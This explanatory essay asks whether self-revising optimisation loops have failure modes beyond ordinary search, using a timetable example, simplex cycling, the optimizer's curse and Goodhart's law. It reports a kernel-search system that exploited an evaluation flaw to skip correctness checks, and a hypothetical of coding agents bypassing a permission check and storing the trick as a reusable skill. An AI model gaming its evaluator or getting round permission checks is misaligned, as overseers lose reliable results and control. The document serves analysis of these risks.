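# Whether self-revising optimisation loops introduce failure modes beyond ordinary search

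## What is an optimisation loop, and when does it revise itself?

An optimisation loop is a procedure that repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them, keeps some and decides whether to continue. Evolutionary algorithms work this way, as do programs that lay out circuit boards or choose settings for other programs. Usually an engineer fixes four things before the run starts: the loop's goal, how it scores candidates, how it proposes them, and when it stops. A loop that keeps all four fixed is *ordinary search*. A *self-revising loop* can change one or more of them through its own steps. Researchers have built small self-revising loops since the 1990s, and language models that edit code have made them much easier to build. Researchers still disagree about whether these loops have their own failure modes or fail in the same ways as ordinary search, over a larger space of possibilities.

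A program that tunes a school timetable, for example, starts from some arrangement of lessons, swaps two of them, checks whether the timetable improved, and repeats until swapping no longer helps.

```
current ← a first timetable
repeat
    candidate ← PROPOSE(current)
    if ACCEPT(EVALUATE(candidate), EVALUATE(current)) then
        current ← candidate
until STOP(history of the run)
return current
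```

Each *candidate* is a timetable. PROPOSE is the *search policy*, the rule for choosing the next candidate. Here it picks two lessons at random and swaps their slots. EVALUATE is the *evaluator*, which gives each timetable 1,000 points, minus 100 for each clash (a teacher due in two rooms at once) and 5 for each idle hour in a pupil's day. ACCEPT is the *acceptance gate*, which determines whether the candidate replaces the current timetable. Here it accepts any candidate with a higher score. STOP is the *stopping rule*, which ends the run after 5,000 rejections in a row. Suppose the current timetable has 2 clashes and 40 idle hours, so it scores 600. If a swap removes one clash but adds 10 idle hours, the new timetable scores 650 and replaces the current one.

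The *target* is the standard by which the result is finally good or bad, and it appears nowhere in the code. Here the target is a week that the school can live with, which the evaluator measures imperfectly. A timetable that puts every class's hardest lesson on Friday afternoon could still score very well. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction formally. A candidate *q* replaces the current program *p* only if a checking procedure *V*(*p*, *q*) returns 1, while a separate function *J* gives the true worth of each. The check is sound if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 always implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), but running the loop does not guarantee this.

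### The same program, editing itself

Suppose the timetable program may also draft a change to one of its own parts every thousand rounds and pass the draft through the acceptance gate.

The mildest revision is to the search policy. In the log, most successful swaps involved the science labs, so the program rewrites PROPOSE to move only lab lessons. Every timetable still gets the same score as before, but the program will never again try a different arrangement of the language lessons, however good.

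An edit to the evaluator, by contrast, can change a timetable's score without changing the timetable. If the program cuts the penalty for an idle hour from 5 points to 1, the timetable that scored 650 now scores 850. The score rises by the same amount whether the edit is a correction (perhaps pupils do their homework in those hours, and 5 points overstated the harm) or a corruption. This is *evaluator revision*. It differs from *evaluator exploitation*, where the scoring stays the same and the loop finds timetables that score well without serving the school.

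A program can edit its target only if the target is written down where the program can change it, for instance in a brief from which the program derives its scoring. It cannot edit a wish that exists only in a head teacher's mind. If the brief asks for short days for pupils, and the program changes this to using as few rooms as possible, later timetables may satisfy the brief very well and be useless to the school. Editing the brief usually changes the evaluator too. If the program edits only the evaluator, the original brief is still in the system and can be used to show that the new scoring is wrong.

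Last, the program revises its stopping rule. A large improvement came late in the previous run, so the program raises its limit from 5,000 rejections to 50,000. Raising the limit once is sensible, but a program that can raise it again whenever it gets close may never finish.

The acceptance gate stays in place in all four cases, because something has to decide whether to accept the edit. When the edit changes the evaluator, it is unclear whether the old version or the new one should judge the change. If the new scoring is used, the jump from 650 to 850 is enough for the edit to be accepted. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, chose the old version. He designed a theoretical program that may rewrite any of its own code. It may replace its utility function, the formula that measures its success, only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the current formula.

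Working systems leave much less of the loop open to revision than this. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a loop whose candidates are programs built around a language model. Each program contains code that solves tasks and code that writes the next generation of programs, and it may edit both. The loop scores every new program on a set of tasks, adds it to an archive if it compiles, and ends after a preset number of rounds. Of the loop itself, the programs can revise only part of the search policy, because in the main experiments a fixed formula picks which archived program produces offspring. The researchers also fixed the evaluator, the task data, the language model and the number of rounds, partly to prevent the programs from gaming the evaluation. They add that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware and its objective. If they are right,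 nobody has yet run a loop that can revise all of itself, and claims about such loops rest on theory.

### Adjusting a parameter and changing the rule

Many ordinary loops change as they run. The timetable program might begin by exchanging whole days and halve the size of its moves after every hundred rejections. By the end of the run it makes much smaller moves, but this is still ordinary search because the halving rule was set at the start and the program cannot change it. The program becomes self-revising when it can rewrite that rule.

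In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) defined learning as modifying a procedure, in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method for making those modifications a procedure of type II, and used "learning of type II" for modifying that method. In Schmidhuber's equivalent terms, a learner's policy is the set of its modifiable parts, and the learner has a "self-modifying policy" if the algorithm that modifies the policy is itself part of the policy.

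Real systems are harder to classify. STaR trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the model writes out chains of reasoning, and the loop keeps those that led to correct answers and trains on them to produce the next round's model. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) counts this as repeating a fixed loop, because the recipe that turns the kept reasoning into new weights is the same in every round. The survey also describes AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another agent that does research. AIDE² changes code and not just numbers, but it is still ordinary search over agents because the agent doing the rewriting stays fixed.

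STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer) is a loop that revises its own search policy. As *Dalek* (2026) describes it, an "improver" program first optimises other programs against a utility function and then receives its own code as input. The weights of the underlying language model never change. Mean performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, so revising the search policy can make it worse.

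*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for such cases, which is to check whether a change that the loop keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. By this test STOP counts as self-revising, but so does STaR if the test is taken literally, since the newly trained model writes the next batch of reasoning. STaR is better excluded, because none of its steps can change the training recipe. Choosing from a fixed set of update rules does not count as changing the rule either. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) treat a learner that switches among update rules as an ordinary online learner with one more layer of selection, though they warn that this layer can itself overfit.

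### Three senses of "distinct", and a test

When a self-revising loop fails, the claim that its failure is distinct from those of ordinary search can mean any of three things:

- **(a)** The loop behaves in a way that no ordinary loop can.
- **(b)** The failure is a familiar one, but a guarantee that held for the fixed loop would have excluded it.
- **(c)** The failure is a familiar one, but it has become harder to detect or undo.

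Sense (a) makes the claim hardest to establish, because a single ordinary loop with the same behaviour would refute it. Such a loop may always exist. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an interpreter, which is a fixed program, can run an improvement procedure that keeps changing, provided the procedure is stored as code.

For sense (b), Wang and colleagues give an example in which a learner labels points between −1 and 1 as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. If the polynomial's degree is capped, learning theory guarantees that, with enough examples, the polynomial the learner picks will very probably do almost as well on new points as the best one available, whatever the distribution of the points. If the learner can instead keep raising the degree whenever this improves its results on the data at hand, it can eventually fit anything, including noise, because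 a polynomial of degree *d* can reproduce any labelling of *d* + 1 distinct points. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds under self-modification if and only if the whole family of predictors the learner can reach has bounded capacity, which is roughly the number of points the family can label in every possible way. The failure here is ordinary overfitting, and self-revision only removes the protection against it. The theorem assumes independent samples from an unchanging source, and a learner without the guarantee may still do well on a particular problem.

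*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about sense (c). It gives a hypothetical example of two coding agents that find the same trick for getting round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high task score with it and applies it in later jobs. A new model trained on records of those jobs may then pick up the trick too, and by that point deleting the stored skill may not remove the behaviour. The paper separates how long a change lasts ("persistence") from what the system can change ("mutable scope"). The second agent needs only a memory that persists, which an ordinary loop can also have.

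To test whether revision caused a failure, we can freeze the revised part at its first version and run the loop again. If pupils end up with long idle days, for example, we rerun the loop with the charge fixed at its original 5 points. If the idle days persist, the program's edit did not cause them and the failure is an old one. If they disappear, the edit mattered, and a further run helps to decide in what sense. In this run, the program starts afresh with the charge fixed at 1 point. If the idle days come back, an ordinary loop with a badly chosen evaluator can fail this way, which rules out sense (a) and leaves the other two open. To test sense (c), we compare the frozen and unfrozen loops by how long a failure takes to find and how much of it survives a return to an earlier version.

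Zhang and colleagues ran a control of this kind, though to measure a benefit. The first version of the program wrote every modification, no matter how far the candidates had evolved, and the loop made little or no progress. A loop that hardly improves has few chances to fail in ways that take skill, so freezing the program that writes the modifications may remove a failure only because it weakens the search. A fair comparison matches the two runs on the score they reach as well as on the number of rounds.

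### Where the question comes from

In the lecture that defined type II learning, Good predicted that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He said the outcome, utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The proposal assumes that an aim given at the start would survive the redesigning. Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected machines to design all later machines and declined to guess what design principles they would use.

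Schmidhuber's answer was to permit no rewrite without a proof that it is useful. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, thought that capable systems would largely preserve their aims on their own. Such a system judges a proposed change by its current utility function, and a future spent maximising something else nearly always scores badly on that function, so almost all such systems will protect their utility functions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists three exceptions, including a system that alters its utility function to make a threat of retaliation credible. He also warned against giving a chess machine the goal of increasing the register that counts its wins, since it could do that without playing. The argument applies to systems that can foresee what their edits will do, whereas the timetable program finds out only by trying an edit and checking the score.

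Some of the present disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The interpreter argument addresses sense (a), but not the lost guarantee in Wang and colleagues' theorem or the stored skill in Gong and colleagues' example. Other disagreements are substantive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds the same bottleneck, the reliability of the evaluator, in every kind of self-improving system it surveys, from bounded self-refinement to open-ended loops, which suggests that the old weakness is still the main one. Schmidhuber, however, insists that his optimality theorem requires all the software to be modifiable, so for him self-revision changes what one can prove about a loop. Omohundro expected capable systems to guard their goals, but Gong and colleagues put "intent drift", a shift in priorities over successive updates, first on their list of risks, while conceding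 that the studies they cite do not by themselves establish it.

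## How do ordinary optimisation loops fail?

An ordinary optimisation loop may never stop, or it may stop with a poor result that sometimes has an excellent score. Seeing either failure in a self-revising loop is therefore not evidence that self-revision adds new failure modes.

### Runs that never end

The timetable program scores a timetable by counting clashes and idle hours, which always takes a finite time. When the candidates are programs, scoring may never finish. For example, EVALUATE has to run a list-sorting program to score it, and if that program never finishes, EVALUATE never returns a score. The stopping rule cannot end the loop, because the loop never gets back to the line that checks it.

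No general method can screen out all such candidates beforehand without also rejecting programs that finish, because Alan Turing proved in 1937 that the *halting problem*, deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes, has no general solution. His result can be shown by assuming that a procedure HALTS(*p*, *x*) always correctly determines whether program *p* finishes on input *x*. One could then write a program D that takes any program *p*, calls HALTS(*p*, *p*), and runs for ever if the result is yes but stops if it is no. When D is run on its own code, it stops exactly when HALTS returns no. HALTS is therefore wrong about D, so it cannot exist. Partial screens are still easy to find. For example, a program certainly halts if every loop in it repeats a fixed number of times, so an engineer can restrict the search to programs of that kind and give up the rest.

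A loop can also run for ever because its target is impossible to meet. Suppose the timetable program is set to stop only when there are no clashes, but one teacher has 31 lessons to give in a week of 30 periods. Every timetable then has at least one clash, so the program never stops swapping lessons. Anyone who counts the periods can see the problem, but the program's log looks the same as that of a run that has not found the answer yet.

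A loop that stops when it can no longer improve its score will also run for ever if the objective has no maximum. The score may grow without limit, as when a plan to maximise profit leaves out the size of the factory. Or it may approach a ceiling that no candidate reaches. If the *n*th candidate scores 1 − 1/*n*, the scores run 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and so on, so each beats the last. An acceptance gate that requires a gain of at least 0.01 would end the second run after fewer than 100 improvements, but it would not end the first. Theorists often assume that a maximum exists. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that a best policy may not exist and then assume that one does.

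Finally, a loop may keep returning to candidates it has already left. The timetable program accepts only higher scores, so every timetable it has left scores lower than the current one and cannot be accepted again. The program could return to earlier timetables if its gate also accepted ties, or if a timetable's score could change during the run.

### Cycling in the simplex method

The best-studied example of such a cycle comes from linear programming. A linear program is the problem of finding values for some variables that maximise a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. A factory might use one to decide how much of each product to make with the labour and steel it has. The permitted plans form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best plan, at least one corner is a best plan. George Dantzig's *simplex method* moves from corner to corner along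 edges that increase the sum being maximised, and stops when no edge does.

The method describes each corner by a *basis*, a list of the variables that may be above zero there, with all others set to zero. Each step, or *pivot*, swaps one variable in the basis for one outside it. There are finitely many bases, so the run would have to end if every pivot raised the score. But at some corners, more limits meet than are needed to fix the point, so several bases describe the same corner. A pivot can then change the basis while the corner and the score stay the same, and the method may eventually return to a basis it has already used.

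Hall and McKinnon, in *The simplest examples where the simplex method cycles*, constructed the smallest kind of problem on which this happens. With two extra limits that keep the score finite, it reads:

```
maximise    2.3·x1 + 2.15·x2 − 13.55·x3 − 0.4·x4
subject to  0.4·x1 + 0.2·x2 − 1.4·x3 − 0.2·x4  ≤ 0
           −7.8·x1 − 1.4·x2 + 7.8·x3 + 0.4·x4  ≤ 0
            x1 ≤ 1,   x2 ≤ 1,   no variable below 0
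```

Four more variables, x5 to x8, measure the slack in the four limits, and the run starts with these in the basis. A common rule brings in the variable with the largest gain per unit. If several variables tie to leave, it removes the one that requires division by the largest number, which keeps rounding errors small. *Bland's rule* ignores these sizes. Of the variables that would raise the score, it brings in the one with the lowest number, and of those that tie to leave, it also removes the one with the lowest number. The two rules give these runs:

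| Pivot | Common rule | Score | Bland's rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 in, x5 out | 0 | x1 in, x5 out | 0 |
| 2 | x2 in, x6 out | 0 | x2 in, x1 out | 0 |
| 3 | x3 in, x1 out | 0 | x3 in, x8 out | 0.21 |
| 4 | x4 in, x2 out | 0 | x4 in, x3 out | 1.75 |
| 5 | x5 in, x3 out | 0 | x1 in, x7 out | 3.25 (stops) |
| 6 | x6 in, x4 out | 0 | | |

The common pivot rule returns to its starting basis after six pivots, then repeats the same six forever with a score of 0. *A collection of cycling problems in linear programming* (Yang, 2021) gives the best possible score as 3.25. The runs diverge at the second pivot, where x1 and x6 tie to leave the basis.

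The proof that Bland's rule never cycles is by contradiction. Suppose a run did cycle, and let *t* be the highest-numbered variable that enters and leaves the basis during the cycle. At the pivot where *t* enters, raising *t* would raise the score, and raising any lower-numbered variable in the cycle would not. At another pivot, *t* leaves and some variable *s* enters, because raising *s* would raise the score. The two bases are two ways of writing the same equations, so the score must change in the same way under both as *s* grows. This is possible only if some variable *r* in the cycle, with a lower number than *t*, could also have left when *t* did. But then Bland's rule would have removed *r* instead of *t*, so there is no such cycle. Since there are finitely many bases and none can recur, the run ends.

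The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers rarely use. *A double-pivot degenerate-robust simplex algorithm for linear programming* (2021) describes a solver that switched to Bland's rule when a pivot made no improvement. Rounding errors still caused difficulties on one standard benchmark, and replacing certain zeros with small positive numbers made the solver more stable. Bland's rule can also be slow. *The Simplex Algorithm in Dimension Three* gives a family of problems on which it visits every corner but one.

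It also does not prevent *stalling*, a long but finite series of pivots with no gain. Hall and McKinnon consider stalling more common in practice and true cycling very rare. Yang writes that many problems in a standard benchmark library have a "degeneracy/cycling issue", but this need not conflict with their account, because the phrase covers possible cycling as well as actual cycling. According to *On the Number of Degenerate Simplex Pivots* (2023), no known pivot rule prevented stalling. The paper proves that a rule exists which allows at most *n* − *m* − 1 pivots in a row without gain, for *n* variables and *m* equations, though using such a rule may still take a lot of computation.

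### What a budget cures, and what it costs

A limit on time or steps ends all of these runs, whatever the cause. If an engineer allows each of 100 candidate programs 60 seconds, scoring them one after another takes at most 100 minutes. But a program that would have given the right answer after 61 seconds gets the same score as one that would never have finished. A ten-minute limit would let the slow program finish, but it would raise the worst case to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

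No formula can take any program's text and compute a time limit long enough for the program to halt if it ever will. Running the program up to that limit would settle whether it halts, and Turing proved that no general method can do this. On a real computer with finite memory, a program that never halts must eventually repeat an earlier state exactly, so in principle one could wait for the repeat. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so the wait quickly becomes impractically long.

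A budget may also make an endless run return a bad answer. On Hall and McKinnon's problem, the common rule returns a score of 0 when capped at 5,000 pivots, whereas Bland's rule reaches 3.25 in five pivots. It therefore helps to log why a run ended. The simplex method has found the best plan if it stopped because no edge raises the score, but if time ran out, its current plan may be the best or far from it.

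### Stopping too early

The timetable program stops after 5,000 rejected swaps in a row, which suggests but doesn't prove that no single swap would improve the timetable. Suppose one swap in 10,000 would still improve it and the program picks swaps at random. The chance of 5,000 rejections in a row is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61 per cent, so the program will probably stop too soon. Raising the limit to 50,000 reduces that chance to below 1 per cent, but every run then ends with 50,000 wasted swaps instead of 5,000.

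Running the program longer does not help at a *local optimum*, a candidate that scores higher than every candidate one move away but not every candidate further off. Suppose the current timetable scores 650. Moving a chemistry lesson would create a clash and lower the score to 550. Moving a physics lesson as well would remove the clash and 12 idle hours, raising the score to 710. The gate rejects the timetable that scores 550, so the program never reaches the one that scores 710.

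The program could restart from other timetables, try two swaps at once, or sometimes accept a loss. *Simulated annealing* does the last of these, accepting a loss of *d* points with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts high and falls on a schedule. At *T* = 50, the program would accept the 100-point loss about 14 times in 100. But a program that accepts losses can return to timetables it has left, so it needs a budget again. All three remedies take extra time, and none guarantees finding the best timetable in a practical amount of time.

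Linear programs do not have this difficulty, because a corner with no improving edge is always optimal. Whether a loop gets stuck therefore depends on the problem, the permitted moves and the stopping rule.

### Picking a winner from noisy scores

So far the score has been an exact count, but many evaluators measure with error, for instance by testing a program on a random sample of tasks. Suppose the true quality of 100 candidates follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise, also with standard deviation 1.

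The gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 5.015, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). By symmetry, the highest draw averages half of that, 2.51. Each score here is the sum of two such draws, one for quality and one for noise, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so the winner's true quality averages only half its score, about 1.8.

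Choosing this candidate was correct, since one picked at random would average 0. The error is treating its score as its true quality. In general, the expected true quality is the score multiplied by *q*²/(*q*² + *e*²), where *q* and *e* are the standard deviations of quality and noise. If the noise doubles to 2, the winner scores about 5.6 but has an expected true quality of about 1.1, so with noisier measurement the winner scores higher but is worse on average.

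Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, a pattern that held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in one of their simulations. The same bias arises when someone keeps rechecking one noisy result and stops as soon as it looks good.

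Measuring the winner again, with fresh noise, gives an unbiased estimate, which is about 1.8 on average. Another remedy is to shrink every score by the factor above. This does not change the winner if all measurements are equally noisy, but it may if some are noisier than others. For example, a score of 4 with a noise of 2 shrinks to 0.8, and a score of 3 with a noise of 1 shrinks to 1.5, so the second candidate is the better choice.

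### When the score stops tracking the target

Selection error is the mildest form of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

Selection error is known as *regressional* Goodhart. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Its players will be better than average at basketball, but their skill will be less exceptional than their height. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart to correct, because a calculation like the shrinking above deals with it.

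In *extremal* Goodhart, a strong search reaches cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may give good readings in ordinary weather but read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A second reading corrects selection error but does not help here, because the gauge will read too low again.

In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure changes its relation to the goal. A company that builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind enough to make its earlier measurements useless.

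*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example, which they say may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. Some people bred cobras to collect the money, and there ended up being more snakes than before.

These mechanisms can be hard to tell apart from the results alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information. If the reward model learns to favour length itself, optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better. This is causal Goodhart, but the researchers expected it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were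 too weak for such strategies, and they warned against extending their results to stronger models.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure has very large errors (the tail of the error distribution).

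Suppose we change the example of the 100 candidates so that one score in 1,000 is faulty, and a faulty score is always 1,000, whatever the candidate's quality. For the larger searches, the table uses the approximations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| Candidates | Winning score, no faults | Winner's true quality, no faults | Winner's true quality, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
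| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With normal noise alone, a larger search always finds a better winner, although the score overstates the winner's quality by more and more. With faults, a search of 10,000 candidates is almost certain to include at least one fault, so its winner is no better than a random pick, and a search of 100 gives a far better result. An engineer can therefore stop too late as well as too early, and cannot tell which is happening from the scores alone because they keep rising in both cases.

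### Exploiting a fixed evaluator

The timetable program can exploit its evaluator even when the scoring has no noise or faults. The evaluator counts a lunch break as an idle hour and deducts 5 points for it. When staff drew up timetables by hand, fewer idle hours meant a better week, because everyone kept lunch free without being told. The program tries timetables that no member of staff would have considered, and it gains points by scheduling lessons during lunch.

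*The AI CUDA Engineer*, published by the Tokyo company Sakana AI in February 2025, describes a system that searches for faster *kernels*, small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor. A language model writes variants, an evaluation program checks their output and times them, and the best ones become starting points for more. Sakana announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions, but outside readers tested some of them and found that the gains were not real. The company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the check for correct output.

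The language model only had to produce, among many variants, some that triggered the flaw in the evaluation code, and the selection step kept them because they scored well. The loop did not rewrite that code, and people at Sakana later strengthened it. In the four-way scheme, this is closest to extremal Goodhart, because the check worked on ordinary kernels but failed on unusual ones that the search reached.

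Exploiting a fixed evaluator might in theory have much worse results than a false speed record. Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its environment well and picks the policy that scores highest on a fixed objective. This objective only approximates what the designer wants, and it depends on outcomes rather than the actions that led to them. Their baseline is the best result possible without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, achieving nothing and harming nobody. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set no higher than this baseline.

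They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capability achieves good outcomes. In the table above, a moderate search also did better than a very large one, but the proof concerns harm and not just wasted effort.

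The argument's main weakness is that a proof cannot establish that real systems meet its conditions. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most exploitation recorded so far has been harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective afterwards. If they are right about capable agents, though, a disastrous outcome would not by itself show that self-revision caused it, because a loop with a fixed objective could produce one too.

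### The baseline failures

The sections that follow use these names for the failures of ordinary search:

| Failure | What happens | Usual remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless evaluation | A candidate never finishes running | Time limit per candidate | Loses slow but good candidates |
| Unreachable target | No candidate satisfies the stopping rule | Step limit | Leaves open whether the target is possible |
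| No maximum | A better candidate always exists | Minimum gain, or a step limit | Settles for less than the loop could reach |
| Cycling | The loop returns to earlier candidates | A rule against repeats, such as Bland's | Can make the search slower |
| Stalling | Many steps bring no gain | Step limit, or small changes to the problem | May end the run early or alter the answer |
| Premature stopping | The run ends while improvements are within reach | Larger budget | Takes longer, and gives more room for exploitation |
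| Local optimum | No single move improves the candidate | Restarts, larger moves, temporary losses | Takes longer, with no guarantee |
| Selection error | The winner's score overstates its quality | Fresh measurement, or shrinking the scores | Needs more tests, or an estimate of the noise |
| Goodhart failure (extremal, causal or adversarial) | The score stops tracking the target | Better measure, or less optimisation | Needs new evidence about the target, or gives up some real gains |
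| Evaluator exploitation | The loop raises its score without serving the target | Repairs and independent checks | Needs someone to find the flaw |

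## Is a self-revising loop just ordinary search over a larger space?

We can always describe a program that edits its own scoring as a fixed program that searches over pairs of a timetable and a way of scoring it. On this view, self-revision is ordinary search over a larger space, and the baseline failures cover everything that can go wrong. However, some guarantees about searching over timetables alone do not carry over to the larger search.

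### Moving the loop's parts into its state

To build the fixed program, we put the timetable, the brief and the code of every revisable part into one record, called the state. A short program then reads its instructions from that record:

```
state ← (timetable, brief, PROPOSE, EVALUATE, ACCEPT, STOP, log)
repeat
    draft ← run the PROPOSE stored in state
    if the stored ACCEPT, using the stored EVALUATE, approves draft then
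        state ← draft
    add this round to the log in state
until the STOP stored in state ends the run
```

None of these lines changes during the run. When the program rewrites its scoring, it changes text in the state, much as a swap changes the place of a chemistry lesson. If the program could rewrite these lines too, some lower layer would still have to execute them, and the processor at the bottom would carry out each instruction the same way before and after the edit. Random choices and outside inputs make no difference, because the fixed program can receive the same ones.

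Theorists already treat ordinary learning algorithms this way. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will bring, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and then corrects that estimate. Suppose a robot's estimates are 1 for turning left and 0.8 for turning right. It turns left, gets nothing and halves the estimate to 0.5, so next time it turns right. The robot's behaviour has changed, but Q-learning follows a single policy throughout, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) remark in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They define a policy as a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action, so turning right after an unrewarded left turn was part of the robot's policy from the start.

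Everitt and colleagues count an action as self-modification when it also selects the policy that will choose the next action. In their model, each action consists of a move in the world and the name of the next policy, and a fixed function maps names to policies. They suggest using programs as the names and a program interpreter as the function. There are more policies than names, so the agent cannot reach some policies, however often it modifies itself.

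But this chain of policies is also equivalent to a single policy. The first policy chooses the first action, and that action determines the second policy, which chooses the second action from the history so far, and so on. Every history therefore leads to exactly one next action, and the rule mapping histories to actions never changes.

So a fixed program can compute anything that a self-revising loop can, and can pass through exactly the same sequence of states. This rules out sense (a), in which self-revising loops behave in ways that no ordinary loop can. Whether a self-revising loop halts is an ordinary halting question about the fixed program and its starting state.

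But this reduction has a gap. Ordinary search uses a fixed evaluator, which gives each candidate one score. The fixed program above compares each draft with the current state using the current state's scoring method, so the same timetable may score 900 from one state and 700 from another. Although the rule for comparing two states is fixed, there may be no single score that ranks all states consistently with it.

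### A gain at every step, for ever

As long as its scoring doesn't change, the original timetable program is certain to halt. Its scores are all multiples of 5 and never exceed 1,000, so a run that starts at 600 can accept at most 80 swaps. Since the program stops after 5,000 rejections in a row, the run ends within 405,000 rounds.

A loop that accepts only strict gains on a fixed score never returns to a candidate it has replaced, so with *N* candidates it accepts at most *N* − 1 changes. It must therefore halt eventually if it stops searching when it finds no further gain.

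The argument fails if the scoring rule can change with the state. For example, three timetables might have no clashes but differ in three other faults. Each is packaged with a scoring rule that starts from 1,000 and deducts 10 points for every instance of one of these faults. The program can adopt only whole packages, and it judges each one by the rule it is using at the time.

| Package | Idle hours | Room changes | Late finishes | What its scoring rule counts |
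|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 10 | Idle hours |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 | Room changes |
| C | 30 | 10 | 20 | Late finishes |

The program starts with timetable A, whose scoring rule counts idle hours. That rule gives A 800 and B 900, so the program adopts B. B's rule counts room changes and gives B 800 and C 900, so the program adopts C. C's rule counts late finishes and gives C 800 and A 900, so the program returns to A. Each switch gains 100 points under the rule in use at the time, and the cycle never ends. Each timetable has 60 faults in total, so the program would have gained nothing under a fixed score that counted all three kinds of fault equally.

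Scoring the change by the new rule does not help. In the move from A to B, room changes fall from 30 to 20, so the change is also a gain under B's rule, and the same is true of the other two moves. Even requiring a gain under both the old and new rules would let the program circle forever, because the fault that gets worse is always the one that neither rule counts. Late finishes, for example, rise from 10 to 30 from A to B.

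We can apply the freezing test by keeping one scoring rule for the whole run. Starting from A, the program ends at B if it always counts idle hours, ends at C if it always counts room changes, and stays at A if it always counts late finishes. None of the three rules produces an endless run on its own, so the cycle depends on switching between them. This is a failure in sense (b), because the program was guaranteed to stop until it could change its own scoring.

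A rule against repeats would end the run at C. But a run that started at B would end at A, so the result would depend on the starting point. If the program could also keep writing new scoring rules, it might run forever without repeating a package.

### The same cycle without self-revision

The obvious reply is that the cycle does not need self-revision. An ordinary program with the fixed instruction "replace A with B, B with C and C with A" would cycle in the same way. So would a rock-paper-scissors player who always switched to whatever beats their own last move.

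In *coevolution*, candidates earn their scores by competing against each other instead of taking a fixed test. A familiar problem there is what Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, call "intransitive superiority", where A beats B and B beats C, but C can still beat A. A population can then return to earlier strategies even though each step looks like progress. Watson and Pollack studied this with simple number games, and distinguished how well a player seems to perform from how well it performs on an external measure.

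Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe the structure behind such cycles. They call a game transitive if every player has a rating and the difference between two ratings gives the result of a match, so the choice of opponent does not affect which player is best. In a cyclic game, each player's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents. They prove that every game in a broad class is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

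For example, suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Averaging each player's results (with a zero for playing itself) gives A a rating of 1, B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −1. Based on the ratings alone, A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1, and A should beat C by 2. The remainder is a cycle in which each player beats the next by 3 points, which is enough for C, the lowest-rated player, to beat A, the highest-rated. In the timetable example, the ratings would all be equal and only the cycle would be left.

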